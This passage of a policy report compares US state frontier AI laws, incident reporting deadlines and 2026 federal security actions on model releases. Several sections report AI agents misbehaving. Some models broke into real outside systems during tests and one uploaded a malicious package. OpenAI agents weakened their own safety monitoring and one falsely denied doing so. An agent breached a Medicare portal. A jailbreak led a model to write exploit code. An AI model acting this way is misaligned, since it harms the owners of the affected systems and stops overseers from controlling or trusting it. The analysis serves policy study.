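Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act, and may not retaliate if they do. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. A developer can apply the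 same policy in its New York offices without breaking New York law, so this is also divergence. The risk falls mainly on employees in New York, who may have to rely on more general employment laws.

### The gap below 10^26

The laws share a more serious weakness, which is that their threshold of 10^26 training operations can miss frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that number. The laws count reinforcement learning toward the threshold, but these models still fall short because Anthropic's figure already includes it, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

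The gap affects a developer differently depending on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. A large company with even one model above the threshold must publish a framework and file ownership details in New York and Illinois, and Illinois also requires it to hire an auditor. The Illinois whistleblower duties apply to the company too. But transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports and the framework itself need to cover only the developer's "frontier models", those above 10^26.

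Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue releases six models in a year, one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and the other five with 6 × 10^25 each. The company is a large frontier developer, but it must publish a transparency report only for the first model. It can leave the other five out of its framework, even if one of them is its most capable model. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. If the company had never trained or begun to train a model above the threshold, it would have no duties under any of the three laws.

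The New York and Illinois laws differ in wording that could affect how long a company stays covered. New York covers a person who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that has ever trained one appears to stay covered. Illinois covers one who "trains, or initiates the training of" such a model. A company whose newer models all fall below the threshold could argue that the Illinois law no longer covers it, though a court might not accept this while its older frontier models remained in use.

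The gap will grow if training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations could match one that took 4 × 10^26 two years earlier. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models, but CSIS notes that legislators dropped that provision when they moved closer to California's approach.

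Anthropic now wants a lower training-compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He added that relying on the current threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed it trained its models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret.

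CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the lower threshold would raise the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. These are outside estimates, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing Anthropic used.

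A lower threshold would still measure computing rather than danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would burden relatively benign models. Testing abilities directly would track danger more closely, but a developer can estimate the computing for a model before training starts and can learn what the model can do only afterwards. Kaplan considers another measure, pretraining loss, as a basis for voluntary limits on AI progress, not as a legal trigger. It reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so a law that used it alone would miss any abilities the model gained from that step.

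Regulators could also use a computing threshold and add dangerous smaller models by name, as the EU's AI Office can. California considered a weaker version. An earlier draft of SB 53 required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, but covering them would have required a new law. The final Act dropped this reporting requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not cover those smaller models either.

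### How much further the EU Code goes

A developer that sells in Europe already faces rules on many of the models that the state laws don't cover. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, so all eighteen or so models in Epoch AI's count would come under its main safety duties. The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models sets out detailed measures for meeting those duties.

The California, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical in the models and risks they cover. CSIS compared the EU Code's safety and security chapter with six state bills, the Seoul commitments and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators. All nine call for a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ more in which models and harms they cover, but much of the variation CSIS found comes from the Code, the vetoed SB 1047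 and a Michigan bill that has not passed.

The Code covers the same dangers as the state laws and adds societal ones, such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It also defines a serious incident without the state laws' threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, injuring 30 people and doing $200 million in damage, that could be a serious incident under the Code, but the harm would be too small to count as catastrophic under the state laws. The Code also requires outside evaluation of a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. California and New York only ask developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

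A company could still write one framework for Europe and all three states, since no state forbids a framework from covering more risks. But state attorneys general might then try to enforce promises the company made for European purposes. The company could make this less likely by putting its measures on manipulation and fundamental rights in a separate document, because the state laws define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk.

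### Will the three laws stay aligned?

Supporters of state regulation see a national standard emerging without Congress. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several state bills on frontier AI shared a core set of policies, and that legislators hoped their laws would become national standards in practice. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, described the signing of the Illinois law as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework". CSIS attributes much of the convergence to the same few companies, civil society groups and experts advising several governments, and to coordination among leading state legislators.

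*AI regulation is coming to your state*, from the think tank Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), takes the opposite view. It claims that none of the states it discusses consulted one another or used the same definitions, and that states continue to diverge in how they define frontier models. This is wrong about the three frontier laws, which share their central definitions almost word for word, though it may be fair for AI law in general, which includes very different statutes on chatbots and automated decisions.

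A better argument is that the laws will diverge as states amend them. SB 53 was less than a year old when Illinois passed its law, and the later laws had already added ownership filings, fees, machine-readable summaries and an audit. New York's rulemaking power could widen the differences. State agencies must also publish annual reports that include any changes they recommend to their own state's law, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. No state has to match another's amendments, and the clauses that let developers comply through an outside standard apply only to federal standards.

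Drift between the state laws is still a prediction, and most of the likely changes would add work without creating a direct conflict. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and the others didn't, a developer would publish more reports for California but could still use the same framework everywhere. Detailed technical rules would be harder to comply with, especially if two states required lengthy tests before a release and neither accepted the other's results.

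## What must a developer report after an incident, to whom and by when?

If a thief copies a developer's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, the developer may have to tell investors within four business days and European regulators within five days. But it may not have to report the theft under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because all three count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A theft can be dangerous long before it injures anyone, because whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

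Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, a publicly traded large frontier developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. The company sells in Europe and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The intruder did not take customer records or demand a ransom, either of which could add other duties.

The table shows the rules that could apply. The state entries come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York and Illinois Acts. CIRCIA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law that still lacks a final rule.

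| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient | Public? | Does a theft that injures nobody count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No |
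| Illinois, SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | No | No |
| Urgent rule in all three states | Discovering that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware of a serious incident involving the model | 5 days for stolen weights | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Yes |
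| Form 8-K | Deciding that the incident is material | 4 business days | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes | Yes, if material |
| CIRCIA | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No | Probably, once the rule takes effect |

### If the theft injures nobody

On Monday the company does not have to report anything to the three states. Its most urgent legal task is to decide whether the theft is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft is very likely material if the stolen model is the company's main product.

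A listed company uses Form 8-K to announce major events between its regular reports. The deadline runs from the day the company decides that the incident is material, and the SEC's rules forbid unreasonable delay in deciding. If the company decides on Monday 4 January, the form is due on Friday 8 January. If the directors take until Thursday 7 January, it is due on Wednesday 13 January. According to a compliance guide, *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, the form must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely material impact. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

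The first European report is due on Saturday 9 January. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) classes the copying of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The reports describe the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

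The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can show compliance with the EU AI Act without following the Code. A company that has not signed the Code would still have to report serious incidents under the Act "without undue delay", but with no fixed deadline in days. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

CIRCIA would give the company until 9 a.m. on Thursday 7 January to report, but the rule will almost certainly not be in force by then. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule was still under White House review on 10 November. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so the earliest date would be about 9 January. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to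 CISA. The company could still report voluntarily, and a federal programme for critical infrastructure information can protect what it submits from disclosure.

Even when the rule takes effect, it may not cover every frontier developer. CISA's 2024 proposal covered most companies above small-business size in the critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology, so it would probably cover a large AI developer. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from October 2026, says that the final text is not public and that it is unclear how much CISA has changed the proposal.

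### Could the theft still count under state law?

The company's lawyers would have to check a second category of critical safety incident, harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk includes the loss of more than $1 billion in property, and all three laws count intangible property, so someone could argue that the theft of weights worth several billion dollars qualifies. But the definition also requires a frontier model to do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a person stealing the weights doesn't meet that condition.

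A company might have to report the theft of its model weights if the thief was an AI agent running on a frontier model with nobody supervising it. The duty to report would then depend on whether the company lost $1 billion in property. The company could reasonably argue that it didn't, because it still has its own copy of the weights and a fall in its share price doesn't count. But its case for not reporting would be less certain than if the thief were human.

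The company would also have to report the theft if its own frontier AI framework promised to notify the authorities of such events.

The New York State Senate's 2025 RAISE bill had a broader definition of "safety incident", which included theft of weights or unauthorised access to them if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under that wording, the company would probably have had to report the theft on Thursday without waiting for an injury. The final Act uses California's definition instead.

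New York kept its legislature's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that the governor had proposed California's 15 days, with reporting required only when an incident had definitely occurred. Under the compromise, developers must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

A narrow definition makes a small state office less likely to miss a serious report among hundreds of minor ones, since software companies face attempted break-ins constantly. But theft of frontier model weights is rare and easy to describe, so a duty to report every confirmed theft would add few reports. The injury requirement also fits poorly with California's stated purpose of informing authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks", because officials can do most to limit the damage before the thief uses the model.

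The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 use a broader definition. A theft of weights also counts under this definition if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property", even if the model is not above the 10^26 threshold. The definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't require the company to report.

### If the stolen model injures someone

Suppose that at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 January, the company learns that the thieves have used the copied model to shut down a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The thieves are also threatening other hospitals. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and the state reporting deadlines run from Wednesday, when the company learned of the injury, not from Monday.

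| Deadline | Filing |
|---|---|
| Thursday 7 January, 3 p.m. | Urgent warning to law enforcement |
| Friday 8 January | Form 8-K, if the company decided on Monday that the theft was material |
| Saturday 9 January | First report to the EU AI Office |
| Saturday 9 January, 3 p.m. | Reports to New York's office and to the Illinois agency and attorney general |
| Thursday 21 January | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services |

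The weakness of the urgent rule in all three laws is that it applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. On Monday the company may have had good reason to fear that the thieves would attack a hospital, but it had no 24-hour reporting duty until they had hurt someone. The rule can therefore help protect later victims of a theft, but not the first.

The triggers matter more if the company is unsure what caused the injury. Suppose that on Wednesday the hospital has strong evidence that the attackers used the stolen model, but investigators confirm it only on 20 January. The company has a reasonable belief on Wednesday, so its Illinois report is due by Saturday 9 January. If "discovering" the incident under California's law means confirming it, the California report is due on 4 February, 26 days after the Illinois one.

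New York's wording is less clear because it joins both triggers with "or". A developer could argue that the 72 hours start when it makes a firm determination, even if it had a reasonable belief two weeks earlier. The argument has little practical value because the Illinois deadline runs only from reasonable belief. A company that files on time in Illinois can send New York the same report and comply under either reading.

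### Which reports can the company reuse?

One short text can serve all four state recipients. The reporting forms in California, New York and Illinois must ask for the same four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model.

The company could send this text to every state on Saturday 9 January, 12 days before California's deadline. This report classes the shared content as duplication and the differing deadlines as divergence. All three laws allow the company to amend its report if it learns more later.

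One warning to a suitable law enforcement agency, such as the FBI, should satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three states. No state requires this warning to go to its own agency. The developer can choose any authority that has jurisdiction and suits the nature of the incident.

The company needs separate documents for Form 8-K and the European report because investors need to know how the theft affects its business, while the AI Office needs to know how the incident happened and what risk remains. The patient's injury might matter little to the company's finances but would be central to the state and European reports. In total, the company would send three written documents and one urgent warning to seven recipients: the FBI, the SEC, the AI Office, and four state offices.

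That isn't many documents for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but the facts may change between Thursday and Saturday. If the 8-K gave 2 January as the date of the theft and the Illinois report gave 30 December, the company would have to explain the difference to two authorities that can sue it. The company could reduce this risk by keeping one dated record of the facts and drawing every report from it.

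### How confidential are the reports?

All three states exempt critical safety incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request. But officials may share reports with other parts of government. In California and Illinois, they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, while in New York the office "may consider" those risks. The New York State Senate extended the exemption to copies that the office sends to other government bodies.

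Illinois is also the only state where the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company under the same Act. New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general, and California's office may pass reports to its own. In CIRCIA, by contrast, Congress generally barred federal and state governments from using information obtained solely through a report to regulate the company that sent it. Without similar protection in the state laws, a company might disclose only what those laws require, particularly if the incident showed that it had broken its own framework.

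A precautionary report may also be less protected from disclosure, because the exemptions cover reports "of a critical safety incident". If the company told all three states about the theft on Monday, before anyone was injured, a newspaper could argue that the event was not a critical safety incident and that the exemption didn't apply. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might still protect the report. But a company that warns officials early can be less sure that its report will stay secret than one that waits for an injury, which gives companies a perverse incentive to delay.

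### If the FBI asks for silence

Suppose that on Tuesday the FBI asks the company to keep the theft secret for a month because agents are tracking the thieves. The company can still report to the states and the AI Office, since those reports are not public, but filing Form 8-K, which is public, would alert the thieves. An informal FBI request doesn't remove the duty to disclose the theft to investors, so without an exception the company would have to refuse the request or break securities law.

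The rule lets the US Attorney General delay the disclosure by notifying the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the form's due date, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a final delay for national security can add up to 60 more. For a form due on Friday 8 January, the three delays would end on 7 February, 9 March and 8 May at the latest. Any longer delay would need the SEC's approval.

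AT&T used this procedure in 2024. According to its Form 8-K of 12 July, the company learned on 19 April of a claim that a hacker had copied call records, and its investigation found that the files covered nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, so AT&T disclosed the breach 12 weeks after it first heard the claim.

The exception works because it names one official to decide, sets a standard for the decision and limits how long the delay can last. Most importantly, it suspends the duty, so the company doesn't have to choose which authority to disobey. Its main weakness is timing. Companies request a delay through the FBI, but the form is still due on Friday if the Attorney General hasn't approved the request by then.

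The exception also covers only disclosure to investors. Neither a state attorney general nor the Commerce Department can grant the delay, and the U.S. Attorney General's decision doesn't extend any state or European deadline. Such an exception is usually less necessary in the state laws because reports under them are confidential. But none of the three incident provisions contains a procedure for postponing a report if a federal agency validly orders the company to tell nobody, including state officials.

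Some companies would prefer to abolish the duty to report cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* collects responses to a petition to rescind that requirement. If the SEC agreed, the requirement would no longer conflict with FBI investigations, but investors might not learn of a theft for months. The delay procedure protects an investigation with less harm to investors, provided that the Attorney General can act within four business days.

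### If a model breaks into someone else's systems

The definitions leave a similar gap when the developer's own model breaks into someone else's systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

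On the facts Anthropic gave, none of the four cases appears to meet the state definition of a critical safety incident:

- Nobody gained unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights.
- The harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Anthropic described no injury.
- Deception of the developer can count without any injury, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

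Only California's law was in force at the time, but the New York and Illinois definitions would give the same result in 2027. A developer would also have no duty to report for a model below the 10^26 threshold, although California and Illinois encourage reporting. Anthropic disclosed the cases publicly between 30 July and 9 September 2026.

The RAISE bill of 2025 might have covered these cases. It covered incidents in which a frontier model acted without a user asking it to, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. But even that wording leaves room for argument, because the testers had asked the models to hack something, although nobody meant them to attack the real systems that they did.

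European rules are more likely to apply, because the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks related to the model. If the breach was serious, the developer could have to report it to the AI Office within five days. It is less clear how the Code applies when both the test and the victim are outside Europe.

The main federal reporting rules make the victim of an incident responsible for reporting it. The 8-K item covers incidents that endanger the filing company's own systems or information, and CIRCIA applies to an organisation that experiences an incident. If a developer's model entered a power company's network, the power company might have to report the intrusion to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. But the power company may not know about the intrusion, and neither rule requires the developer to tell it.

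In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The shortest possible gap between the breach and OpenAI's report, from 30 June to 1 September, is 63 days, more than four times California's 15-day limit. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

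A shorter deadline in the American state laws would not have helped, because the breach caused no known injury and so the deadline would never have started. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer reports it to state officials, who may share the information with other authorities but don't have to tell the victim. All three states accept reports from the public, but a victim can report a breach only after learning of it. Requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their model has entered would inform victims more directly than another report to a regulator.

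The deception category may become the most important of the four because it requires no injury. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

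That case comes much closer to the state definition, but it is unclear whether it meets two of the conditions. The model must use deception to subvert the developer's controls, and here the agent made the false denial after it had weakened them. The behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes the initial judgement on both conditions, with little outside evidence. A company that considers the behaviour benign therefore has an argument for not reporting it, and the state may never learn enough to challenge that judgement.

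Evidence on how developers use that discretion should come from California's Office of Emergency Services, which from January 2027 must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If the office received few or no incident reports for 2026, despite the events that companies disclosed publicly that year, this would suggest that the definition is too narrow, though it could also mean that some companies failed to report.

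### What happened to the federal plan for one form?

The federal government has tried to simplify cyber-incident reporting for several years. In *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 52 federal reporting requirements. Of these, 45 were in effect, under 22 agencies, and the other seven were proposed. No single company faces all of them, since many apply only to one industry, such as banking or pipelines.

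DHS recommended that agencies share a definition of a reportable incident, a reporting form and a deadline of 72 hours after a company reasonably believes such an incident has occurred. It also recommended that agencies consider when to delay public notice, as the SEC's rule now allows, and study whether companies could file through a single portal. DHS couldn't change other agencies' rules, so it asked them to adopt its models where practicable and asked Congress to remove legal barriers.

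Three years later, companies still have no common federal form. CISA was supposed to finish the CIRCIA rule by October 2025 but did not send it to the White House until 1 October 2026. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings that CISA held in June to gather more views on the proposal. Many earlier comments had asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other federal rules.

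The government says it has taken this criticism seriously. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements. Outsiders can't yet check whether that effort succeeded. On 9 November CISA introduced a new voluntary form with more detailed questions about attackers' methods, but as Mascellino noted, the agency did not announce whether companies would use it under CIRCIA.

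Companies still complain about the overlap. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (October 2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that the Government Accountability Office's latest expert panel heard again that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Ampyx Cyber has an interest in the problem because it advises such companies, but the DHS count supports its basic point.

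More of these rules share a deadline than share a reporting form. CIRCIA, New York and Illinois all require a report within 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company could track one deadline for all three if they covered the same event. But the two states don't require a report when model weights are stolen and nobody is injured. Aligning the deadlines reduces paperwork, but the authorities still differ on which events must be reported.

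An exception in CIRCIA could remove some duplicate reporting. A company that must send substantially similar information to another federal agency, within a similar time, can skip the separate report to CISA if the two agencies have agreed to share reports. The company would still have to file state reports, and the exception would do little to reduce overlap with Form 8-K, which gives investors less technical detail than CISA would need.

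The states use an interoperability clause, which lets a developer meet the state duty by following a federal reporting standard that the state has recognised. New York also requires a copy of the federal report at the same time as the federal filing, but California does not. The Illinois General Assembly added a condition that the federal standard also require independent audits of the developer's catastrophic risk assessment and its incident reporting.

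CIRCIA is a poor candidate for recognition in any of the three states. Congress wrote it for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each state recognizes only a standard intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI. CIRCIA also wouldn't cover some events that the states do, such as a model deceiving its developer without any break-in. Illinois's recognition clause also calls for audits, which CIRCIA doesn't require.

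## What happens when federal security decisions meet public and state duties?

A developer can read the state laws and most reporting rules before it has to obey them, but officials made the federal security decisions of 2026 through a private letter, informal requests and a document that the White House has not published. The decisions took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days and delayed the general release of an OpenAI model by 13. No public evidence shows that they forced either company to break a state law. Several such conflicts are possible, though, and the secrecy makes it hard to judge how likely they are.

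### From voluntary tests to an export order

Before June 2026, the federal government relied mostly on cooperation. CAISI tested models under agreements that gave it no power to stop a release, and the White House also made direct requests. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and officials intervened over its release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the officials had no specific legal authority to block the release. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that risked worsening its already poor relationship with the government.

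President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave this cooperation a formal structure. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who receive a model after a government review of up to 30 days. An earlier draft had a 90-day window. According to The Washington Times (2026), companies reportedly feared that this window would delay products or stop them from sharing models with testers in allied countries.

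The 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not limit how much longer the public may wait. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, trusted partners could have it by 31 March, but a general release in May would still be consistent with the order.

The order's disclaimer about licensing is also narrow, because it only prevents officials from using that section of the order as authority for a mandatory licence. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

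Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The US and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including company employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that the concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit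 one.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result.

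On 26 June, Commerce let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own testers had a high opinion of safeguards that its leadership had considered inadequate.

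### Did Commerce have the authority?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreign nationals of every country.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes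 reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". Export law fits model weights well, and it might also cover a model's answers if they contain the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. But Rozenshtein doubts that it covers all remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

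On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued over the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied, as a company would be expected to when disobedience could bring criminal charges.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 generally available on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", in a statement quoted by RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. The government approved a broad launch by 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

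No published order required OpenAI to wait, and officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen Commerce force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It is therefore difficult to tell how much OpenAI cooperated out of shared concern with the government and how much out of fear of the same treatment. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

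### The unpublished review framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and discussed it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials also said they might later extend the framework to open-weight models, which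 anyone can download.

### One supplier, two federal policies

While some federal offices were working with Anthropic on these arrangements, the Department of Defense was trying to exclude it as a supplier. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the company's models for every lawful purpose, as Common Dreams reported, and directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge later ruled against the designation. The administration was still defending it in federal court in August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

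Anthropic said it worked closely with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies for the ten weeks to the end of June, as they developed the approach in the executive order. The Department of Defense, which labelled Anthropic a security risk, also oversees the NSA, the agency that decides which of Anthropic's models the framework covers. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. The government could treat Anthropic as too risky for defence work while encouraging a hospital to use its most powerful model.

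These policies are inconsistent, but they don't place directly conflicting obligations on Anthropic, which can lose defence business and still let CAISI test its models. A conflict with state law could arise if a developer had written limits on military use into its frontier AI framework and the department then demanded that it drop them. The developer could avoid breaking its promise by amending and republishing the framework before changing its terms.

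Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export directive. His reaction gives other developers reason to wonder whether a security decision might also be a punishment, though it doesn't show that Commerce acted out of hostility.

### Where the federal actions meet other duties

The table compares the federal actions with a developer's other duties and commitments. Only California's frontier AI law was in force during these events.

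| Federal action | Other duty or commitment | What happened in 2026 | What could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review before release | State transparency report, due by deployment | No known conflict | Direct conflict, if secrecy terms cover facts the report must contain |
| Release to approved partners first | The same report | No known conflict | Divergence, because the report may be due before the public release |
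| Ban on access by foreign nationals | Service to customers | Operational incoherence | The same again, unless developers can check nationality |
| The same ban | Work by the company's own foreign staff | Staff lost access, but no known breach of another duty | Operational incoherence, if those staff are needed for required safety work |
| The same ban | Testing by foreign evaluators | Evaluators lost access, but no known breach of another duty | Direct conflict with a European demand for access |
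| Government-set release date | The developer's frontier AI framework | No known conflict | Divergence, if promised tests and the review need the same weeks |

#### Secret reviews and public reports

A secret review and a public report are usually compatible because they happen at different times. The government sees the model before release, and California's report is due only when the developer deploys it. SB 53 also lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect national security or comply with federal law. Anthropic publicly discussed the government's testing of Fable, so officials evidently didn't treat the existence of every review as secret.

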